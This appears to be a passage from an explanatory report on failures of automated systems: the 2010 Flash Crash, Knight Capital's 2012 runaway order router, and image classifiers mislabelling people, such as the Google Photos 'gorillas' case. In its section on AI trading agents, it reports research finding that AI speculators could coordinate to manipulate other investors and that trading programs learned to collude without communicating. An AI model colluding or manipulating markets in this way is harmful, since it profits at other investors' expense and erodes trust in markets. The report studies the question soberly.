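Automated selling of index futures had already played a part in a much larger crash. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Many pension funds were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sold index futures when share prices fell and bought them back when prices rose. The strategy could limit one fund's losses in a large market, but when many funds used it at once, each fall in prices triggered sales that pushed prices lower and triggered more sales. A presidential task force under Nicholas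 Brady found that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, roughly a fifth of all futures sales. How much of the crash they caused is still disputed, partly because prices also collapsed in countries where few funds used the strategy. In 1987 computers calculated how much to sell and people in trading pits carried out the futures orders, whereas by 2010 a program could do both.

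### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous on 6 May because of Europe's debt crisis. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told senators that one measure of volatility had risen as much as 61% above the previous day's level.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the order in a joint report that September without naming the seller. Reuters, citing internal CME documents, identified the seller as Waddell & Reed in *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010). The firm used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones, and set it to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

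High-frequency traders were among the first to buy. Together they took on about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, and then some began selling aggressively to reduce their holdings. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares. In just over 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the price of an E-mini fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth that morning.

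At that moment CME's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Some traders leave "stop" orders in the system, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can set off the next. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points. The final version of *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

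Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and then climbed 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, returning the E-mini to roughly where it had started. The algorithm kept selling during the first part of the recovery, until it had sold the remaining 40,000 contracts.

For many individual shares and ETFs, the largest price falls came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically in response to unusual price movements, and some firms stopped trading altogether. Falling prices also triggered ordinary investors' stop orders, which became orders to sell at whatever price was available. In some shares the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", offers at prices such as one cent that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and ETFs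 took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but a sale at 59% below the earlier price was not cancelled. Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations arbitrary and a bailout for sellers who had chosen to accept any price.

### How a 9% rule sold faster as buyers disappeared

A limit of 9% sounds cautious. In the three days before the crash, an average of 2,397,639 contracts changed hands in each 405-minute session, or about 5,920 a minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold

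0.09 × 5,920 ≈ 533 contracts a minute,

and would have needed about 2 hours and 20 minutes to sell all 75,000.

But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can rise even when nobody wants to keep them. Suppose a fast trader buys 100 contracts from the algorithm and resells them to a second trader, who resells them to a third. Volume rises by 300, although no long-term investor has bought anything. The algorithm counts all 300, and its rule then allows it to sell 27 more.

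Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Eight times the volume means eight times the selling, or about 4,260 contracts a minute. At that rate the whole order would take less than 18 minutes, compared with the actual time of about 20.

The reselling peaked just before the pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this "hot potato" trading. Under a 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume allow about 2,430 contracts of new selling, roughly twelve times the change in those traders' holdings.

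A simple model shows when such a rule becomes unstable. Let *B* be the volume per minute from everyone else's ordinary trading and *V*ₜ the total volume in minute *t*. Let *m* be the number of times a contract changes hands, counting the algorithm's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. Then

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09*mV*ₜ.

If 0.09*m* is less than 1, volume settles at *B* / (1 − 0.09*m*). Otherwise it keeps growing until the order is complete or something interrupts it. With *B* at 5,920:

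| Trades per contract (*m*) | Volume per minute once settled | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,505 | 585 |
| 5 | 10,764 | 969 |
| 10 | 59,200 | 5,328 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The critical value of *m* is 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. The model ignores panic selling by others and treats *m* as fixed, though it probably rose as long-term buyers became scarce. Both simplifications make the rule look safer than it was. The rule would have passed any test in a calm market, because long-term buyers soon bought the contracts. A price limit would have broken the loop by stopping the algorithm's sales once the price had dropped too far.

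### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that the large order had set off the crash in a market already short of buyers. Their main lesson, which the SEC Historical Society quotes in *Transformation & Regulation*, was that in stressed conditions "the automated execution of a large sell order can trigger extreme price movements". They compared the order with an earlier one, when the same fund manager sold a similar number of E-minis using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

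The exchange disagreed the next day. CME Group (2010) called the order a legitimate hedge of a $75 billion portfolio and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller had sold more than half of it while prices were rising, and had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. In a May statement reported by CNNMoney (2010), Waddell & Reed had already defended itself as a "bona fide hedger" that had not meant to disrupt the market.

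CME had a commercial interest in showing that its market was not at fault, but its figures are consistent with the staffs' figures. If the algorithm sold 35,000 contracts during the fall, it sold the other 40,000 of its 75,000, or 53%, during the recovery. The 5% figure is plausibly explained by the algorithm's use of the previous minute's volume, which made it fall behind whenever trading accelerated. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the later one's. The seller could still have started the fall despite its small share in the last minutes, because by then other traders were reselling contracts it had sold them earlier.

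CME's point about the recovery is harder to answer, because the same algorithm, with the same setting, sold more contracts while prices rose than while they fell. The number of long-term buyers differed between the two periods. Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts as "fundamental" buyers or sellers if they ended the day with a sizeable net change in their position, and measured how much each group bought or sold overall.

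| | Fall, 2:32 to 2:45 | Recovery, 2:45 to 3:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's sales | about 35,000 | about 40,000 |
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Shortage of fundamental buying | 33,934 | none |
| Change in E-mini price | −5.1% | +6.4% |

During the fall, the shortage was almost exactly the size of the algorithm's sales. This supports the staffs' conclusion, although some other sellers may have been reacting to price falls that the algorithm had helped cause. In the recovery, lower prices brought in enough buyers to absorb even heavier selling. So the order was probably necessary for a crash of this size and speed, but it was not sufficient.

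#### High-frequency traders

The public mostly blamed high-frequency trading. In a June 2010 survey of financial advisers, more than 80% named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in the 2014 version of their paper that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

They explain the harm with an example. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at a price of 1,000.00. Fast traders notice that these orders are about to run out, sell 100 contracts to fill them and immediately offer to buy at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point cheaper and make $1,250 in total. Slower market makers, who did not cancel their orders in time, now own contracts that have lost value. In calm markets, this only makes a price change happen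 a few milliseconds sooner. When prices are already falling, it speeds up the fall and gives market makers a reason to withdraw.

The data fit this account. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all sales that immediately filled a waiting buy order. For the last 100 contracts before a price drop, their share of these sales was 55%.

The final version of the paper makes a narrower claim, that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling when prices fell. A pattern that is harmless on most days can still be dangerous on a bad one, so this finding does not clear the traders of blame, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The test was also fairly weak, because the fall lasted only 808 seconds and a test on so short a period could easily miss a real change.

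The paper and the staff report are not independent evidence. Kirilenko worked for the CFTC, and the staffs based part of their narrative on an early version of his group's analysis. Kirilenko and his colleagues thought it unlikely that other researchers would ever be able to check the results, because the trading records are confidential.

#### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. On 6 May his program had placed large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close, so they almost never traded. Prosecutors said that these orders at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. They made it look as though far more people were waiting to sell than really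 were.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He had spoofed on many other days when no crash occurred, and he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the low. His false orders may well have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon, when they were needed. It seems likely that he contributed to the crash, but much less likely that his role was decisive.

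#### Later reconstructions

Several academics have since looked for causes outside the large order, and Kirilenko and colleagues summarise this work in the final version of their paper. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the normal link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from helping the other. Ananth Madhavan finds that the ETFs whose prices collapsed to stub quotes were those whose trading was spread most thinly across exchanges. This helps to explain why shares and ETFs fared so much worse than the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange where a pause applies to everyone.

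Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller only waited for buyers and never submitted an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trading, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders, which specify a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best available price. If they are right, Nanex was wrong, but the phrase "without regard to price" also overstates how aggressive the seller was.

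David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara claimed that their measure of "order-flow toxicity" had provided a warning, because it was abnormally high for hours before the crash. The measure estimates how likely market makers are to be trading with people who know more than they do. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later found that it had peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of volatility. The claim of an early warning is therefore much less certain than the account of the 9% rule.

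### Was it a failure of "complex AI"?

The program at the centre of the official account was a simple rule-based system, not the "complex AI" trading software blamed in the 2016 timeline that listed the crash as an AI failure. Its main setting was a single percentage, and it was not trained on data. Gensler told the senators that an investor could choose some execution algorithms with a few clicks in a drop-down menu. In the trade-press column *The Telltale Trade*, Daly called the program a "fire-and-forget algorithm" and attributed the crash to a badly timed trade.

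Whether the algorithm failed is also debatable. It sold 75,000 contracts at about the rate its users had chosen, so in that sense it did its task correctly. The users presumably also wanted to avoid driving down the price at which they were selling, and the mistake was choosing a rule that did not account for this.

High-frequency traders' software was more sophisticated, and some of it may have included models fitted to data. Nobody outside the firms can rule this out, because the trading records identify accounts and not the code behind them. But the crash can be explained without machine learning. Investors' stop orders, which follow one of the oldest and simplest rules in finance, contributed as much as anything else to the one-cent trades. The complexity came from the combination of many simple rules, each of which responded to prices or volumes that the others had changed.

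The label "AI" is therefore misleading if it suggests that a machine's judgement failed, although software did set the size and timing of the orders and reacted faster than people could intervene.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and later flash crashes

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but none was triggered on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

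The five-second pause in the E-mini was stronger evidence for such rules. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more short pauses, arguing that they give slower traders time to decide what price to pay. A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since lower prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the timing is striking, and the pause also interrupted the trading volume that the 9% rule depended on.

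In June 2010, regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The exchanges soon extended the rule to other shares and to ETFs. The SEC banned stub quotes later that year, and Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing in futures markets.

In 2013, price bands replaced the single-share pauses. The bands move with a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, they normally lie 5% above and below that average, so if a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A $40 share can no longer suddenly trade at one cent unless the band fails.

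The thresholds for market-wide trading halts also changed in 2013, to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the new 7% threshold would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. The new rule first halted trading in March 2020, on four days, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

These measures have prevented an exact repeat, but not other flash crashes. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* lists two later episodes. In one, on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. The new price bands, which covered shares and ETFs, did not apply to government bonds.

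The bands did apply on 24 August 2015, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,000 points in early trading amid real worries about China's economy. They triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and ETFs. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but some ETFs still fell far below the value of the shares they held. Because many of those shares were paused or not yet open, arbitrageurs could not tell what the ETFs were worth and had less reason to buy them. Exchanges later changed the way they reopen trading after a pause.

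The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016. Currency trading has no central exchange that could halt trading. CME paused its own sterling futures, but central bankers who studied the episode thought the pause might have made matters worse, because other traders had been using the futures price as a guide.

A case in Europe on 2 May 2022 is closer to that of Waddell & Reed, because an algorithm again carried out a wrong instruction. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it and passed $189 billion to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. The main Swedish index briefly fell about 8%.

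Price bands work best when one exchange, or a closely coordinated group, can pause trading in every instrument that traders use to judge a price. They limit how far a price can move, but they do not prevent badly judged orders within that range. A single firm's defective program can still lose a large sum there, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

### AI trading agents

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in Portugal that agents built on learned models could cause a "market meltdown". Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that she is concerned that many firms might use agents with similar training and data. In a crisis, these agents could all respond to the same signal in the same way before anyone had time to intervene.

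Funds that use similar models are more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on an average day, and the chance that 30 or more sell is below one in ten million. If they all use the same model and data, the average is still ten, but all 100 sell together on about one day in ten. A regulator who tested each fund separately would find no difference between the two cases.

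Breeden distinguishes this from the algorithmic trading of the past, but the basic danger is old. Portfolio insurers in 1987 also responded alike to the same falling prices. Another possible precedent is the week of 6 August 2007, when several large quantitative funds suffered sudden heavy losses while the overall market moved relatively little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one fund's hurried selling hurt others whose statistical strategies had led them to similar positions. They inferred this from simulated trading, without access to the funds' records. Agents may have less human supervision, and their behaviour may be harder to predict than a 9% rule.

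*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, thinks autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of traders to buy and sell at reasonable prices. Liquidity disappeared in this way from the E-mini's order book at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010. Collusion is a different problem, because it requires agents to respond to one another in a way that benefits them at other people's expense.

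Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou of the Wharton School have modelled a version of this. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen, as portfolio insurers did. Speculators who can push a price up far enough to attract these investors can then sell to them at a profit. In earlier simulations with Yan Ji, Dou and Goldstein found that trading programs could learn to collude without communicating. These results show that such behaviour is possible in a simplified market, but it is not known how likely it is in a real one, with many more competitors and with regulators watching.

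*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that some professional traders doubt agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an obvious interest in saying so, and recent forecasts that AI would arrive slowly have often been wrong. But the risk of rogue agents is a serious concern, because a firm is liable for what its agent buys and sells. The traders' doubts weaken Breeden's argument less than they may seem to, because agents could cause trouble without replacing most traders. On the day of the 2010 crash, 16 accounts handled more than a quarter of E-mini volume.

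As of early December 2026, no public inquiry appears to have traced a market-wide disruption to a learned trading model. This is only moderately reassuring, because firms keep their models secret and investigators usually work from records of orders and trades, in which a sale by a neural network looks the same as one by a fixed rule or a person.

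## Knight Capital's runaway order router, 2012

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital traded nearly 400 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes. The firm, based in Jersey City, was a market maker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, much of it for brokers that serve ordinary investors. Knight's losses began with one program on one of its own servers, unlike the Flash Crash, which had involved many firms' programs reacting to one another.

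The program, called SMARS, was an order router, which splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges that have shares available. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, the router might buy 400 on one exchange and 300 on another, count 700 so far, and send another child order for the remaining 300. It stops when the count reaches 1,000, so if the count fails, it keeps buying.

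SMARS was plain software and not AI, although it chose and sent each order without a person's approval.

### How a function unused since 2003 came back into use

The fullest public account is the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in its SMARS router, but left the code in place. A flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order, could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. This disabled the count in Power Peg. Nobody retested the function, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nobody used it.

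In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) won approval for its Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer small investors slightly better prices from 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the programme and reused Power Peg's flag to activate it. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new code. It began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

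The flag now had a different effect depending on which server received the order.

| | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New code (seven servers) | Normal routing | Normal routing under the new programme |
| Old code (one server) | Normal routing | Power Peg, with no working count |

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after some early orders had reached SMARS, a Knight system began sending internal emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the fault, but it did not report how many similar emails staff received on a normal day, which would affect how good an opportunity they were.

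### Rates per order and per second

After the market opened, seven servers handled flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that these parent orders were filled but did not pass this information to SMARS, the order router.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. The table divides the totals by 212 orders and by 2,700 seconds.

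| | Total | Per customer order | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 18,900 | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 1.9 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, long plus short | $6.65 billion | $31 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $2.2 million | $170,000 |

At these average rates, Knight would have lost $1.7 million during a ten-second glance at an error message and more than $50 million during a five-minute meeting about its cause. Trading seems to have started more slowly, however. A New York Times analysis found that NYSE volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, before peaking at 9:58. Knight would therefore probably have lost less than the averages suggest if it had stopped the router in the first minute.

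Much of the loss came from closing the positions. Knight's trades had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and the firm then had to sell the shares for less than it had paid, as Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. The final loss was about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted positions.

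The NYSE cancelled the trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum, so Knight had to bear the cost of nearly all the others. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. Its share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, according to INSEAD Knowledge, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, Getco.

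### The repair that spread the fault

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that some Knight employees and NYSE officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and alerted Knight's managers. Senior staff also saw a large position growing in an internal account called the 33 Account. This account collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market.

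One attempted repair made the problem worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the flagged orders that kept arriving then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Going back to the old software was reasonable. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the web engineer John Allspaw points out that engineers often respond to trouble with new software by going back to the last version that worked. But Knight's old version had worked only because nobody was sending it flagged orders. To go back safely, the team would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders. They needed to understand the fault to know that, but they could have disconnected the router without understanding it.

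The SEC did not publish the time of this repair or how much of the loss it caused. The repair may have contributed to the peak in volume at 9:58, but other traders reacting to the price swings could have too.

Many trading firms had a *kill switch*, a command that immediately stops a firm's automated trading. Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues could not understand why Knight took more than half an hour to stop. One possible reason is that market makers, unlike other fast traders, have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). Knight's error was plainly major, but someone still had to recognise that and accept the consequences of shutting down before a kill switch could be used.

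### The market access rule

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident. In November 2010 it adopted the market access rule, which covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some of them had been letting customers trade under the firm's name without any checks on their orders, a practice known as "naked" access. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the regulator gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would already have sent orders worth

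1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

The rule therefore requires firms to apply automatic limits before an order reaches the market. A firm must set a maximum for its total exposure and reject orders that would exceed it. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or appear to be duplicates.

Exposure has to include orders the firm has sent but the market has not yet filled. Suppose a firm with a limit of $100 million holds $90 million of shares and has another $50 million of buy orders waiting. A check that counted only completed trades would approve another $5 million order, and the firm could soon own $145 million of shares.

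Knight had several controls, but none could stop SMARS. Its price check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. The average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a check on each order's size would probably not have flagged them. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

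The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight clearly knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses exceeded a set amount.

The most precise safeguard would have been a check comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. For a customer order of 1,000 shares, the check would have blocked any child order that took the total above 1,000. A cap on total exposure would have acted later but covered many more kinds of fault. The next table shows the cap's estimated effect, assuming that positions grew at the average rate and cost 7 cents per dollar to close.

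| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until the router stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a very generous cap would have prevented more than 90% of the loss. The estimates of the remaining loss are probably too high, since smaller positions would have moved prices less. But a cap that is too low stops legitimate trading. A firm with a tenth of the market needs a large overall cap, though an account meant for unmatched trades can have a much smaller one.

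A cap on positions can also miss a router that repeatedly buys and sells the same shares. Martens (2012) quotes an analysis of one stock's trading that morning by Eric Hunsader of the market-data company Nanex. The trades alternated between buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, losing about 15 cents a share some 40 times a second. At 100 shares a trade, that is $600 a second, even though the position hardly grows. Comparing incoming with outgoing orders would catch this, as would a limit on losses.

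#### The $12 million penalty

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its losses from the accident, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the market access rule. It found that Knight, in its compliance reviews, had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

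Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Objections to the SEC's account

The finance scholar Jayanth Varma argues in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* that Knight made its worst mistakes before the rule existed, when it left unused code in place in 2003 and failed to retest it in 2005. He suspects that the SEC padded its case because a fine for one badly copied file would have looked awkward. He also calls it absurd to demand that a router check orders that earlier parts of the system have already checked, which he compares to making every routine in a program ask for the customer's password again.

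The first point is right about the origin of the fault, but the missing limits were a separate breach that continued until the day of the accident. The password comparison is weaker because all 212 customer orders were valid when they entered SMARS. The router itself then created the bad orders, so no earlier check could have caught them.

Allspaw objects more broadly that the SEC's order lists broken rules but does not explain why Knight's engineers thought their system was safe. He warns of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. If Knight had lost $1,000, few people would have called its controls unreasonable. This is a good argument against blaming the technician or the people who ignored the emails, but it is much less persuasive about the exposure limit, because the SEC had required one, and explained why, well before the accident.

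*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and so quickly that people cannot intervene. Knight fits this description well, because the 2005 change and the flag reused in 2012 were each harmless alone but together produced nearly 1,500 trades a second. Perrow also thought that safety devices often add complexity and create new dangers. An exposure cap still seems worth having, but his argument is a reason to keep it simple and separate from the router.

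### Limits on total exposure in other automated systems

The fault in Knight's accident was in hand-written code, so the accident is not evidence about how often learned models make bad judgements. Sending a single test order with the flag set to the eighth server could have revealed the fault.

An exposure cap is useful for learned models too, because it works regardless of what caused a mistake. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that has traded only with machine-learning models since 2014. European rules in force since 2018 require trading limits and controls against erroneous orders both at Tyler Capital and at firms whose algorithms follow hand-written rules. The trading firms Min and Borch interviewed generally also had kill switches.

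American brokers now face the same problem with AI agents. Dewan reports in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats* that the brokerage industry's regulator warned about agents that act autonomously in December 2025. The market access rule already covers orders that such agents send to an exchange through a broker, but its effect depends partly on enforcement. Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, writes in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC now puts fraud ahead of technical violations and has drastically reduced enforcement. If the SEC also enforces the market access rule less, firms will have less reason to test their order limits before an accident.

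Outside finance, it is often harder to decide what a cap should count. Every share order has a size and an approximate price, so a computer can add up the exposure before sending the next one. The harm from Knight's router also built up over millions of small trades, so there was time for a limit to take effect. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 killed two people with a single decision to fire, and a cap that allowed even one launch would not have saved them.

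## Image classifiers that mislabel people and objects, 2015 to 2025

An image classifier assigns photographs to categories. Unlike Knight's order router, it is a learned model. To distinguish a gorilla from a person, or a gun from a packet of crisps, it uses millions of numbers set during training rather than a written rule.

A photograph reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each primary colour at each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The network combines these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score for each label on a fixed list. A common last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

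share for label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)),

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score for label *i* and *k* is the number of labels. Here is how it works for two images and three labels.

| Label | Raw score, image A | Raw score, image B | Share, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | −5 | 93.6% |
| Cat | 2 | −8 | 4.7% |
| Horse | 1 | −9 | 1.7% |

Image B fits all three labels badly, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "dog" still gets 93.6%. The classifier has no "none of these" label, so it has to label a picture of a teapot as a dog, a cat or a horse. Training raises the correct label's share on the example images but does little to control the scores for images unlike them. Some systems score each label separately or hide labels that score below a threshold. These methods help only if unfamiliar images get low scores, which they often don't.

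### Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which automatically labelled users' pictures so that they could search them. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that the app had filed pictures of himself and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas", and complained on Twitter.

CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine Alciné's account. The "gorillas" label took 15 hours to disappear from the account, according to NextShark's *Google’s Photo Recognition Software Thinks Two Black People are ‘Gorillas’*. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quotes Google as saying it was "appalled" and Zunger as calling the error one of the bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Zunger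 promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and more care with certain words in photos of people.

Google then stopped its photo app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Wired found in 2018 that the block was still there and also covered chimpanzees and monkeys. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) describes a test in which reporters loaded 44 images into four companies' apps and searched for what the images showed.

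| App | Gorillas, other apes and monkeys | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | No results | Mostly accurate |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the written word "gorilla" | Mostly accurate |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Similarly broad results |
| Microsoft OneDrive | No results | No results |

Google's and Apple's software could both find lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people than gorillas do. Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a picture, did not name a gorilla but returned photographs of other gorillas. So the software could probably recognise the animal, and Google had chosen to withhold the word. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment.

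That seems to be the latest published retest. In May 2024 Google announced a search feature for the app based on its Gemini models. *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024) presented the feature as a more intuitive way to find pictures. These models can answer free-form questions, so deleting one entry from a list of labels would no longer be enough to block the word "gorilla". It is unclear whether the new search finds gorillas.

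#### Training data, testing and the cost of an error

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data for Google Photos had contained too few photographs of Black people. Their explanation is plausible, since Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But Google never published the make-up of its training data or its error rates by skin tone, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

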